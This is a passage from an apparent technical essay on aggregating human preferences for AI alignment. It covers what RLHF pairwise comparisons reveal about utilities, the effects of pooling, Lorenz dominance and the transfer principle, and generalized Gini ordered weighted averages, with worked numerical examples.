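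*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats countries in an opinion survey as groups. It uses the same formula for every country to score how closely a language model's answers match that country's, then takes the minimum, average or maximum of the scores. The shared formula makes the scores easy to sort, but it doesn't show that an equal mismatch is equally bad for two countries. The direction of the scale also matters, because one of the paper's scores is a distance for which 0 means a perfect match. The minimum of that score, as the formula is written, belongs to the best-served group.

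### What pairwise comparisons reveal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, raters see two responses and choose the better one. The developer fits a reward model to their choices and then trains the language model to earn high predicted rewards. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater chooses x over y with probability

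1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

This formula depends only on the difference between the utilities. A rater chooses x 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 95% of the time when it is about 3. Adding 100 to all of a rater's utilities changes no probability, so comparisons can't identify their levels.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example of how preference data can yield correct differences in value but misleading levels. A decision-maker can keep or replace an engine. Keeping it is worth 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it is worth −0.5 at either. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, implies values for keeping and replacing of 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and of 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The differences, 1.5 and 0.7, are correct, but keeping the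 engine wrongly appears better at high mileage than at low. The data can't correct this error because every comparison is between two actions at the same mileage. The same problem arises when comparing utilities between people, because each rater compares responses only from their own point of view.

The units of utility can also differ between raters, because the model treats inconsistent choices as random noise and measures utility in units of that noise. If two people care equally about a choice but one is tired and answers less consistently, the tired rater will appear to care less. Someone with a trivial but perfectly consistent preference will appear to care a great deal.

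Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume that there is a reference option every rater values at 0, which would give utilities a common zero, and that the noise has the same size for every rater, which would give them a common unit. The raters' choices can't confirm either assumption.

### Pooled comparisons

Developers usually pool all comparisons and fit one reward function, without recording or using raters' identities. Suppose that in one population, half the raters choose x over y 90% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time, while in a second population everyone chooses x half the time. The pooled rate is 50% in both. If y is worth 0 to everyone, then x is worth 2.2 to half of the first population and −2.2 to the other half, but 0 to everyone in the second. Leximin ranks y above x in the first population and ranks them equally in the second, but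 a developer can't tell from the pooled rate which population gave the answers.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point for utilities that are linear in a fixed set of features. If training and deployment have the same mix of questions, a model trained on pooled data affects everyone's expected welfare exactly as if it answered each question by copying a randomly picked rater. The training data matter only through the share of raters who chose each answer. Rawat similarly describes pooling as an aggregation rule that the developer adopts without stating it.

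Sorting doesn't strictly require knowing who has which utility, since a sorted vector records only how many people have each one. With linear utilities and enough varied questions, a statistician could in principle recover the distribution of tastes from unlabelled answers. But Aouad and colleagues note that the error of general methods shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features. Halving the error then takes about 2^d times as many comparisons, and their experiment uses 2,880 features.

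Pooling can even get the average wrong. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people slightly prefer option 1 to the reference option, giving it a utility of 1, and 30% strongly oppose it. If the opponents' utility is −10, the average is −2.3. But supporters choose option 1 in 73% of their comparisons, so it gets 51% of all choices and the pooled model ranks it first. Making the opponents' utility −1,000 would hardly change that share, because they already reject option 1 almost every time. More generally, when the feature differences follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit weights each rater by how variable their choices are, so people with firm views count for less.

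Aouad and colleagues propose a sign estimator, which fits which option the majority prefers in each pair and ignores the size of the majority. If tastes are distributed symmetrically around their average, the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair. They tested the method on 200 simulated people, built from interviews with real Americans, and 43,834 pairs of responses. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly fell from 12% to 8%. The improvement is useful, but the theory requires symmetry. In the 70/30 example, where opinions are lopsided, the sign estimator would also choose option 1. Even an accurate estimate of the average would not provide the individual utilities that sorting requires.

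### Fitting utilities person by person

If developers record who made each choice, they can fit a separate utility function for every rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this for four kinds of decision, including choices between language-model responses by 2,387 people. They checked each fit on choices that they had held back. They also estimated how much each person's participation affects everyone else's welfare, once from each of two random halves of the data, and calculated how well the two sets of estimates agree:

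| Decision | Comparisons per person | Choices predicted correctly | Log loss | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 0.285 | 0.90 |
| Food donations | 45 | 79.5% | 0.447 | 0.46 |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 1.005 | 0.08 |
| Language-model responses | 57 | 74.5% | 0.512 | 0.39 |

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes, and giving every option a 50% chance yields a loss of 0.693. The fitted utilities for trolley problems have a higher loss than that, even though they predict 60% of choices correctly. They often get the direction of a preference right but overstate its strength. This is a serious problem when sorting utilities, because strength determines who ends up in which position. The kidney data are far better, but few raters will answer 480 questions, and even those who did changed their answers to 6.9% of repeated questions.

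Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people disagreed mostly about direction in the trolley and language-model data, but mostly about magnitude in the kidney and food data. More data wouldn't settle the question of units, because a large magnitude may mean that a person cares more or only that they answer more consistently, and the choices alone can't separate the two. Raters who know that magnitudes count could also exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in ordinary pooled training, a rater gains by answering more decisively than they feel.

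A common zero is easier to agree on than a common unit. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare against a model that picks between the two options at random. In the language-model data, some people fell below this baseline both under pooled training and when the model maximized total welfare. Multiplying someone's utilities by ten doesn't change whether that person is above or below the baseline. A developer can therefore identify who falls below it, and require that nobody does, without comparing units across people. Deciding which of two people below the baseline is worse off still requires a common unit.

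## Generalized Lorenz dominance

In the running example, sorted dominance leaves policies B, C and D. C and D have the same total utility of 15, but C divides it more evenly. Lorenz dominance takes this into account by comparing the utility of the worst-off person, then the combined utility of the two worst-off people, and so on up to the whole population.

The Lorenz vector of a utility vector x is the list of running totals of its sorted entries:

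L(x) = (x(1), x(1) + x(2), …, x(1) + x(2) + … + x(n)).

The kth entry, Lk(x), is the total utility of the k worst-off people. We say that x Lorenz-dominates y if Lk(x) is at least Lk(y) for every k and larger for at least one k.

| Policy | Sorted vector | Lorenz vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5, 9 | 1, 6, 15 |
| B | 2, 6, 9 | 2, 8, 17 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 10, 15 |
| D | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 7, 15 |

C is ahead of D in the first two running totals and level in the third, so C dominates D, which rules D out. C is also ahead of B in the first two, but B is ahead in the third, so neither dominates the other. Choosing between B and C requires assigning specific weights to the positions.

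Lorenz dominance keeps every result of sorted dominance, so A stays eliminated.

### Running totals and shares

Lorenz dominance is named after Max Otto Lorenz, who in 1905 proposed a curve to show how concentrated wealth is. Kleiber (2005), in *The Lorenz curve in economics and econometrics*, gives the modern version, which shows what share of total income the poorest 10%, 20% or any other fraction of households receives. Plain Lorenz dominance compares these shares, while generalized Lorenz dominance compares running totals of income, starting with the poorest household.

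The two comparisons agree when totals are equal but can conflict otherwise. Under C, the worst-off person gets 33% of the total and the two worst-off people together get 67%, compared with 12% and 47% under B. Plain Lorenz dominance would therefore eliminate B, even though B has the highest total.

In *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, a training module for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Bellù and Liberati (2005) show that comparing income shares can be misleading. Five people have incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. If the third income rises to 11, nobody loses, but the share of the two poorest falls from 20% to 19.1%, so plain Lorenz dominance doesn't rank the change as an improvement. If the richest person's income falls to 13 instead, nobody gains, but every poorer group's share rises, so plain Lorenz dominance does rank the change as an improvement. Generalized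 Lorenz dominance ranks the first change as an improvement and the second as a worsening.

Shares also require a meaningful zero, which utilities often lack. The worse-off person has 25% of the total under (1, 3) and 33% under (10, 20). If we add 10 to every utility, the shares become 46% and 40%, and the order reverses. Running totals avoid this problem because adding 10 to every utility raises Lk by 10k under both policies.

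### The transfer principle

Under D, person 1 has 8, person 2 has 4 and person 3 has 3. Moving 1 unit from person 1 to person 2 leaves (7, 5, 3). Moving 2 more units from person 1 to person 3 then leaves (5, 5, 5), which is policy C. According to the transfer principle, each step is an improvement. Economists name the principle after Arthur Cecil Pigou and Hugh Dalton, who proposed it for incomes.

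Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, apply the transfer principle to the values that a policy gives to several agents. They allow a transfer of any size up to the gap between two agents' utilities. Transferring the whole gap only swaps the utilities, which makes no difference under outcome anonymity, and transferring more would widen the gap. The principle is more powerful when combined with Pareto dominance. For instance, they show that (11, 11) is better than (12, 9) by first transferring 1 unit, which gives (11, 10), and then raising the second entry by 1.

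Anonymity alone doesn't imply the transfer principle. Suppose a rule ranks outcomes by the sum of people's squared utilities. For utilities of zero or more, this rule satisfies outcome anonymity and Pareto dominance, so it respects sorted dominance and ranks B above A, by 121 to 107. But it also ranks D above C, by 89 to 75, so it favors inequality even though it treats people equally in the sense that names don't matter.

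### Three descriptions of the same ordering

The main theorem about Lorenz dominance connects the running totals to transfers and to welfare functions. An increment raises one person's utility and leaves everyone else's alone. A function f is concave if each further unit of utility adds no more to f than the unit before it. For two utility vectors x and y of the same length, the following statements are equivalent:

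1. Lk(x) is at least Lk(y) for every k.
2. Some finite sequence of transfers and increments turns y into x.
3. f(x1) + … + f(xn) is at least f(y1) + … + f(yn) for every non-decreasing concave function f.

Magdalou and Moyes (2008), in *Social Welfare, Inequality and Deprivation*, list these conditions and others. One of the others extends the third statement from sums to every anonymous welfare function that never falls after an increment or a transfer.

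The second statement implies the third because neither an increment nor a transfer lowers the sum. Since f is concave, a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person raises the recipient's term by at least as much as it lowers the giver's.

To show that the third statement implies the first, we use f(t) = min(t, c), which counts utility only up to c, and choose c = y(k), the utility in position k of y. The k worst-off people under y count in full and the other n − k count as c, so the total for y is exactly Lk(y) + (n − k)c. The k worst-off people under x contribute at most Lk(x) and the others at most c each, so the total for x is at most Lk(x) + (n − k)c. By the third statement, the total for x is at least the total for y, so Lk(x) must be at least Lk(y).

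It remains to build x from y. We sort both vectors and raise the best-off position in y until y's total equals x's. If the vectors still differ, we find the lowest position h where y is above x, and the nearest position g below it where y is below x. Such a g must exist, because otherwise y's running total at h would exceed x's. We then move utility from h to g until one of the two matches x. The positions in between already match x, so the transfer keeps the vector sorted and never raises a running total of y above x's. Each transfer makes at least one more position match x, so n − 1 transfers are enough.

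For D and C, this procedure produces the two transfers described above. For (9, 12) and (11, 11), it first adds 1 to the best-off position, giving (9, 13), and then transfers 2 from that position to the worst-off.

Functions that rank C and D the same way may rank B and C differently. Summing the square roots of the utilities gives 6.86 for B, 6.71 for C and 6.56 for D. Capping each person's utility at 5 and then summing gives 15 for C and 12 for both B and D.

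The theorem builds on the comparison of running totals for vectors with equal totals, which, as Kleiber notes, Godfrey Hardy, John Littlewood and George Pólya introduced in 1929. *An Axiomatic Approach to Robustness in Search Problems with Multiple Scenarios* (2012) credits them with the link to transfers, which they published in 1934, and Chong with the 1976 extension to increments. The economists Serge-Christophe Kolm (1969) and Anthony Atkinson (1970) connected the Lorenz curve to social welfare. According to Foster and colleagues, Atkinson showed that, for a fixed total income, the Lorenz curve ranks one distribution above another exactly when every sum of an increasing, strictly concave function does. In 1973, Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and David Starrett dropped the requirement that welfare be a sum, and in 1983 Anthony Shorrocks allowed for different totals.

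Perny and colleagues conclude from the theorem that Lorenz dominance is the smallest transitive relation that respects Pareto dominance and the transfer principle. Anyone who accepts those two principles and transitivity must accept every ranking that Lorenz dominance makes, but can leave all other pairs unranked.

### Second-order stochastic dominance

Economists who study risk also arrived at this ordering, which they call second-order stochastic dominance. Harsanyi's impartial observer has an equal chance of being in any position, so each distribution of utilities is a lottery for the observer. First-order stochastic dominance between two such lotteries is sorted dominance. For the second-order version, a position with utility u has a shortfall of t − u from a threshold t if u is below t, and no shortfall otherwise. One lottery second-order dominates another if its expected shortfall is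 no larger at any threshold and smaller at some.

*A new class of nonparametric tests for second-order stochastic dominance* (2023) defines the relation by the area under the cumulative distribution function up to t, which equals the expected shortfall below t. This connects to the theorem because counting a person's utility only up to t gives t minus their shortfall, so comparing shortfalls at every t is the same as comparing sums of min(u, t).

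In the example, total shortfalls below a threshold of 5 are 3 under B, 0 under C and 3 under D. Below a threshold of 9, they are 10, 12 and 12. C's shortfall is never larger than D's. It is smaller than B's for thresholds between 2 and 7 but larger above 7, so the comparison of B and C depends on which shortfalls matter.

The increments and transfers also have counterparts in risk theory. *Optimal Loss Allocation and Reflected Free Boundaries in Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that any second-order improvement splits into a first-order improvement followed by a change that reduces spread but keeps the average the same.

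An observer who dislikes risk need not accept the transfer principle. Harsanyi's observer maximizes expected utility, and C and D both have an expected utility of 5. Any dislike of risky incomes is already built into the utilities, so to prefer C, the observer would have to dislike risk in utility itself. Amiel and Cowell (2001), in *Risk and Inequality Perceptions*, also raise the empirical doubt that people may think about risk and inequality on quite different grounds, even though the standard theories use similar axioms for both.

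### Transferring income and transferring utility

The usual defence of income transfers is that a pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If everyone's utility is the same concave function of income, a transfer from rich to poor raises total utility, or at least doesn't lower it, so a utilitarian, who cares only about that total, can support it.

This argument doesn't apply to transfers of utility. When person 1 loses 3 units in the move from D to C and the others gain 3, the total stays at 15 by definition, so a reason to prefer C has to come from somewhere else. One possible reason is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called "the priority view", that a benefit matters more morally the worse off its recipient is. On this reading, f in the theorem expresses how much a given level of well-being should count, rather than how much anyone enjoys anything. People who agree about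 the facts can disagree about how much it should count.

A utilitarian still has little reason to object to Lorenz dominance. The last entry of the Lorenz vector is the total, so a policy is never dominated by one with a lower total. A utilitarian loses nothing when D is eliminated, since C is just as good by their standard. The transfer principle therefore adds to anonymity, but its main critics are people who think an unequal distribution can be better than an equal one with the same total.

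Some of them have respectable reasons. Person 1 may have 8 under D because they worked harder than the others. In *Prioritarianism and Equality of Opportunity*, Brunori, Ferreira and Peragine (2021) find that anonymity and the transfer principle, in their general form, both conflict with equality of opportunity. They can remove the conflict by restricting the cases to which the two axioms apply. A developer who adopts these restrictions would need to know more than the utilities, because a sorted vector doesn't record why anyone is badly off.

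The utility version does have one advantage over the income version. It catches harmful side effects of income transfers, which the income version would miss. Foster and colleagues construct a three-person market in which such side effects reverse the result. The richest person gives some goods to both of the others. The recipients spend what they get on the good they already buy, its relative price rises by a sixth, and one of them can then afford less than before. Utilities go from (600, 600, 610) to about (593, 601, 608). Income is more equally distributed, but every running total of utility has fallen, so the original situation Lorenz-dominates the new one.

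The utility version still needs comparable units. Peter Hammond's 1976 equity principle avoids this requirement by approving any change that narrows the gap between a better-off and a worse-off person without reversing their positions. But it approves such a change even when the better-off person loses 1,000 units and the worse-off person gains 1, which is much harder to accept than a one-for-one transfer.

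### Questionnaire evidence

Economists long treated the transfer principle as obvious for incomes. *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle* (Amiel and Cowell, 1996) argues that Pigou and Dalton left several readings of it open and that the modern reading may not match how people see inequality.

Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, gave a questionnaire with numerical examples and verbal questions to 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany. They concluded that the transfer principle was not universally accepted. According to *Does the Gini index represent* (2024), approval was especially low for transfers that didn't involve the people at the extremes of the distribution.

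The questionnaire provides less evidence about anonymity. Jancewicz, who repeated it with Polish students, lists its five topics in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, and anonymity is not among them. A typical numerical question was whether incomes of (10, 16, 20) are more unequal than (5, 8, 10), without saying who received what.

Jancewicz's results also suggest caution in interpreting the answers. In the original study, 47% of students agreed in a verbal question that doubling every income leaves inequality unchanged, but only 30% also answered a second question consistently with that view. Some respondents (9% of the original sample and 24% of the Polish one) said that inequality stays the same both when every income doubles and when every income rises by 5, although these views conflict. Jancewicz interviewed some of the Polish students and found that several had used "the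 same" to mean "I don't know". Most of the interviewees who had given both answers no longer judged the distributions equally unequal once they had to rank them together.

Low approval of an axiom in such a questionnaire may therefore partly reflect confusion. The students were also judging income inequality, not whether a distribution of well-being was better overall. The studies show that not everyone finds the transfer principle obvious, but they don't show that people would reject it for utilities after thinking it through.

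### A weaker transfer principle

Magdalou and Moyes look for a principle that sceptics might accept. They use deprivation, a measure of how far a person lags behind those who are better off, which the economist Nanak Kakwani used in 1984 to compare income distributions. The transfer that turns (1, 3, 5, 7) into (1, 4, 4, 7) takes 1 from the third person and gives it to the second, while the richest contributes nothing and moves further ahead of the third. Magdalou and Moyes approve a transfer only if everyone at least as rich as a contributor gives up the same amount.

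The ordering for this weaker principle lies between sorted dominance and Lorenz dominance. Its test replaces each running total Lk(x) with Lk(x) + (n − k)x(k), which counts everyone above position k as having only as much as the person at k. The test values are 4, 10, 14 and 16 for (1, 3, 5, 7) and 4, 13, 13 and 16 for (1, 4, 4, 7), so neither distribution dominates.

In the running example, C's test values are 15, 15 and 15, and D's are 9, 11 and 15. C still eliminates D, because the transfers that turn D into C take only from the best-off person. This makes the case against D stronger than it first appears, since it doesn't depend on the kind of transfer people find least convincing.

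### A higher total prevents dominance

Lorenz dominance cannot rank some pairs of distributions, even very different ones. For example, (8, 0) and (3, 4) have Lorenz vectors (0, 8) and (3, 7). The second is higher for the worst-off person but lower in total, so neither dominates. Bellù and Liberati state the general rule for incomes that a distribution with a lower mean can never dominate one with a higher mean.

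A policy with a slightly lower total cannot dominate, even if it is much better for the worst-off. Suppose one policy gives 100 people nothing and one person 1,001, while another gives all 101 people 9.9. The second policy's total is only 999.9, so it cannot dominate the first. By the third statement of the theorem, dominance requires the sum of f(t) over everyone's utilities t to be at least as high for every non-decreasing concave function f, including f(t) = t, which gives the total. To reject the first policy, a developer has to decide that the position of the worst-off counts for more than the total, and by how much.

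### Between sorted and Lorenz dominance

Some decision-makers may want to favour the worse-off less strongly than Lorenz dominance does. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, offer them an adjustable criterion, which they apply to transport planning. For a number λ between 0 and 1, x λ-Lorenz-dominates y if the mixture

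λ · (sorted x) + (1 − λ) · L(x)

Pareto-dominates the same mixture for y. Setting λ = 1 gives sorted dominance, and λ = 0 gives Lorenz dominance.

Entry k of the mixture equals x(k) + (1 − λ)Lk−1(x), which is the utility in position k plus a fraction of the total for everyone below. Under the criterion, when x replaces y, a position may therefore lose at most 1 − λ times the combined gain of the positions below it. With λ = 0.5, for example, the best-off position may lose up to half of what all the others gain.

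Michailidis and colleagues prove that the sets of undominated policies are nested. Lowering λ can remove policies from the set but never add any, and all the sets lie inside the set of Pareto-efficient policies. The proof first shows by induction that λ-Lorenz dominance implies Lorenz dominance for every λ. The induction starts at the worst-off position, where the mixture is just x(1). If x's running total is at least as high as y's at position k − 1, it is also at least as high at position k, because any loss at position k cannot exceed the total gain at the positions below it.

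For the second step, let λ₁ be smaller than λ₂. The mixture for λ₁ is a weighted average of the mixture for λ₂ and the Lorenz vector, with weights λ₁/λ₂ and 1 − λ₁/λ₂. If x λ₂-Lorenz-dominates y, each entry for x is at least as high as the corresponding entry for y in both vectors, and therefore in their average. So x also λ₁-Lorenz-dominates y, and a smaller λ eliminates the same policies and possibly more.

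Michailidis and colleagues describe λ as a way to move between Pareto and Lorenz dominance. But even at λ = 1, the comparison does not depend on who gets which utility, so policy A is eliminated at every value of λ although it is Pareto efficient.

A developer who wants pure transfers to count as improvements has to set λ to exactly 0. In a pure transfer, the highest position that changes loses exactly as much as the positions below it gain, and any λ above 0 allows it to lose only part of that amount. In the move from D to C, the best-off position loses 3 and the others gain 3, so even λ = 0.001 stops C from eliminating D. If C gave one person 6 instead of 5, the best-off position would lose only 2, and C would eliminate D for every λ up to 1/3. The parameter therefore determines how much extra utility a transfer must create before it counts as an improvement.

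## Ordered weighted averages

To choose between B and C, a developer has to decide how much each position in the sorted vector counts. An ordered weighted average (OWA) gives each position a weight. If the weights w1, …, wn are zero or more and add up to 1, a utility vector x gets the score

OWA(x) = w1·x(1) + w2·x(2) + … + wn·x(n).

The weight w1 goes to whoever is worst off, so rearranging the utilities doesn't change the score. An ordinary weighted average would attach w1 to person 1 and violate outcome anonymity.

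The computer scientist Ronald Yager introduced OWAs under this name in 1988, but his convention sorts from the highest entry down, which can reverse a result. The weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give C a score of 5, the best of the four policies, when the worst-off position comes first. If the best-off position comes first instead, C still scores 5 but ranks last, while B scores 6.7. When the entries are costs, Yager's order puts the worst entry first. *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (2022), which minimizes the OWA, accordingly uses non-increasing weights for a cautious decision-maker. Anyone who copies weights from a paper or a software library therefore needs to check the direction of sorting and whether the numbers are benefits or costs.

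### Familiar rules as choices of weights

Several common ways of scoring a policy are OWAs:

| Weights, worst-off first | Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Minimum | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Average of the worst-off two | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Mean | 5 | 5.67 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | Median | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | Maximum | 9 | 9 | 5 | 8 |

A weight of 1/k on each of the k lowest positions gives the average utility of the k worst-off people. This is the minimum when k is 1 and the mean when k is n.

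The median and the maximum conflict with the transfer principle. If the middle person under A gives 1 unit to the worst-off, the sorted vector changes from (1, 5, 9) to (2, 4, 9). This is an improvement under the transfer principle, but the median falls from 5 to 4.

Leximin is not an OWA, but OWAs can approximate it as closely as we like. Suppose each position's weight is a tenth of the weight before it. With unnormalized weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, C scores 5.55, D 3.48, B 2.69 and A 1.59, which is also leximin's order. For any finite menu, a small enough fraction reproduces leximin exactly, but no single fraction works for every menu. With a tenth, a fifth policy giving (4.9, 4.9, 100) would score 6.39 and beat C, although leximin ranks it below C. OWAs satisfy continuity, which requires that a strict ranking survive small enough changes in the numbers. Gajdos (2001), in *Les fondements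 axiomatiques de la mesure normative des inégalités*, notes that lexicographic rankings violate it.

### Generalized Gini functions and the Lorenz vector

Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, studied the OWAs that respect the transfer principle. These are the generalized Gini functions, whose weights never increase from the worst-off position to the best-off:

w1 ≥ w2 ≥ … ≥ wn ≥ 0.

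The standard example uses the odd numbers as weights, with 1 for the best-off position, 3 for the next, and so on down. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, divides them by their sum, n². From worst-off to best-off, the weights are then 3/4 and 1/4 for two people, and 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 for three. The score equals the mean multiplied by 1 minus the Gini index. B, for example, has a mean of 5.67 and a Gini index of 0.27, so it scores 4.11.

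A short calculation connects these functions to Lorenz dominance. The utility in position k is the difference between two running totals, x(k) = Lk(x) − Lk−1(x), with L0 = 0. If we substitute this into the OWA, each Lk with k below n appears twice, once multiplied by wk and once by −wk+1. Collecting terms gives

OWA(x) = (w1 − w2)·L1(x) + (w2 − w3)·L2(x) + … + (wn−1 − wn)·Ln−1(x) + wn·Ln(x).

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the coefficients on the running totals are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. C has the Lorenz vector (5, 10, 15), so it scores 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, as before.

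It follows that Lk(x) is at least Lk(y) for every k exactly when x scores at least as high as y under every generalized Gini function. If each running total of x is at least as high as that of y, then so is its score, because non-increasing weights make every coefficient in the identity zero or more. Conversely, for each k, the average of the worst-off k people is a generalized Gini function and equals Lk/k. So if x scores at least as high as y under all these functions, Lk(x) is at least Lk(y) for every k.

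If the weights are positive and strictly decreasing, all the coefficients are positive, and a policy that Lorenz-dominates another always scores strictly higher. With zero or equal weights it may only tie, as C and D do under the mean. Menahem Yaari proved the corresponding theorem for curves of income shares in 1988. *Mean-Spread-Preserving Transformations* (Aaberge, 2003) sets out that theorem and notes that such results carry over to generalized Lorenz curves.

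All sums of concave functions also rank a pair the same way exactly when Lorenz dominance ranks it. The choice between the two families therefore matters only for pairs that Lorenz dominance does not rank, such as B and C.

### How much loss at the top a gain at the bottom can justify

Moving from C to B takes 3 from the worst-off position, adds 1 to the middle and adds 4 to the top, so B wins if w2 + 4w3 exceeds 3w1. B wins by 5.67 to 5 with equal weights, but C wins by 5 to 4.6 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 favor the worse-off less strongly, and B still wins by 5.15 to 5.

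The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their positions. Since 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, a gain of 1 for the worst-off position offsets a loss of up to 2.5 for the best-off position, provided that nobody changes position. The same gain offsets a loss of at most 1.67 for the middle position.

Weights that seem reasonable for three people can have different effects for a million. Under the standard Gini weights, the worst-off of a million people counts 1,999,999 times as much as the best-off, but only about twice as much as the average person. Suppose everyone starts with the same utility, and a new policy gives all but one of them an extra 0.01. The Gini function ranks the new policy higher as long as the remaining person loses less than about 5,000 units. Under total utility, the limit is about 10,000, so the extra weight on the worst-off only halves the harm that one person may have to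 bear for tiny benefits to the rest.

A developer could instead reserve a tenth of the weight for the worst-off position, regardless of population size, and divide the rest equally among all positions. The limit then falls to about 0.09 units, even though the others together gain almost 10,000. Many people would find both limits unreasonable.

### Axioms for the family

Many other anonymous formulas favour the worse-off, so the weighted sum needs a justification. Weymark's relies on a restricted form of additivity. Under this condition, if the vectors x, y and z all rank people in the same order, with ties allowed, then x is at least as good as y exactly when x + z is at least as good as y + z. For instance, x and y could be incomes from work, and z income from savings.

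The restriction to a common order is essential. Suppose three people have utilities (2, 6, 9) under B and (5, 5, 5) under C. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C leads by 0.4. Adding (0, 1, 3) to both preserves that lead. Adding (6, 2, 0) produces (8, 8, 9) and (11, 7, 5), and B then leads by 8.2 to 6.8, because the addition reduces inequality under B and creates it under C. Anyone who cares about such inequality will reject additivity for all vectors, which together with anonymity and Pareto dominance would leave only the sum of utilities.

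To see why restricted additivity leads to a weighted sum, consider two sorted vectors x and y that tie. If x/2 were better than y/2, adding x/2 to both would make x better than the midpoint (x + y)/2, and adding y/2 to both would make the midpoint better than y. That would make x better than y, contradicting the tie, so x/2 and y/2 must tie too. Adding y/2 to both then shows that the midpoint ties with y. By repeating the argument and using continuity, we find that every vector on the line between x and y ties with them. Sets of equally good vectors are therefore flat, and additivity makes them parallel, so a weighted sum represents the ranking. Pareto dominance rules out negative weights, and the transfer principle rules out weights that increase towards the top.

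*A controversial proposal concerning inequality measurement* (Yaari, 1988) derives linear measures of inequality from axioms about a policymaker's preferences. *Linear measures, the gini index, and the income-equality trade-off* (Ben Porath and Gilboa, 1994) starts with axioms for comparing distributions that have the same total. Extending these axioms to distributions with different totals again gives linear functions. For the Gini index, the extension combines total income with a measure of inequality.

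In the running example, we can write such a combination as the total minus c times the sum of the gaps between every pair of people. B scores 17 − 14c and C scores 15, so C ranks higher if c is above 1/7. The standard Gini weights correspond to c = 1/3. The axioms don't fix c, because a ranking of distributions with equal totals doesn't determine how much total utility to give up for smaller gaps.

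Linearity also means that the weights don't depend on how well off people are in absolute terms. If three people have the same utility, giving each of them one more unit raises the score by 1, whether they are starving or comfortable. Someone who thinks the gain matters more when they are starving must reject the additivity axiom or argue that the utilities already reflect the difference.

### Setting the weights

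A developer with a million stakeholders can't choose a million weights one by one, but a formula with one parameter can produce them all. Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*, introduced the best-known family. In the notation used here, its weights are

wk = [(n − k + 1)^δ − (n − k)^δ] / n^δ.

The weights are equal when δ = 1, are proportional to the odd numbers when δ = 2, and concentrate on the worst-off position as δ grows. In the running example, C overtakes B when δ reaches about 1.35.

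When δ is a whole number, the score is the expected utility of the worst-off person among δ people drawn at random with replacement. For B and δ = 2, there are nine equally likely pairs. The lower utility is 2 in five of them, 6 in three and 9 in one, which gives the average of 4.11 found earlier. The standard Gini weights offer one person in a million so little protection because two random draws will almost never include that person. Giving the worst-off position half the total weight would require a δ of about 693,000.

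The formula also determines where in the distribution a transfer matters most. Aaberge and Mogstad (2010), in *Robust Inequality Comparisons*, distinguish functions that give more importance to transfers near the bottom from those that give more to transfers near the top. The standard Gini weights fall in equal steps, so a transfer between neighbouring positions has the same effect anywhere in the distribution. With δ = 3, the weights for three people are proportional to 19, 7 and 1, so a transfer from the middle to the bottom has twice the effect of one from the top to the middle.

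Yager's approach starts from a phrase such as "most people do well". A function Q, which rises from 0 to 1, gives the degree to which a share r of people counts as "most". When n people are ranked from best-off to worst-off, the weight on position k is Q(k/n) − Q((k−1)/n). If Q(r) = r², the weights for three people are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, which are the standard Gini weights in Yager's order. Replacing r² with r^δ gives the whole Donaldson–Weymark family. The same Q gives weights for a population of any size, but the meaning of "most" doesn't determine whether to use r² or r³.

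#### Asking a decision-maker

Another option is to infer the weights from judgements about particular distributions. *Capturing Preferences for Inequality Aversion in Decision Support* (Karsu, Morton and Argyris, 2017) reports that managers generally can't state how they trade fairness against efficiency. They may find it mentally difficult, or politically difficult because stakeholders might resent learning exactly how much they count. Managers can more easily say which of two distributions they prefer.

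*Active Preference Learning Based on Generalized Gini Functions* (Bourdache and Perny, 2019) turns such answers into limits on the weights. In one of its methods, for example, a decision-maker would choose between (0, 12, 12) and (4, 4, 12). Choosing the first implies that 12w2 is at least 4w1 + 4w2, so w2 is at least half of w1. Choosing the second implies that w2 is at most half of w1. Each answer halves the range of possible values for one weight. The method needs at most n⌈log2(1/δ)⌉ questions, where δ is now the permitted error as a fraction of the largest possible score. For 10 stakeholders and an error of 5%, that is at most 50 questions.

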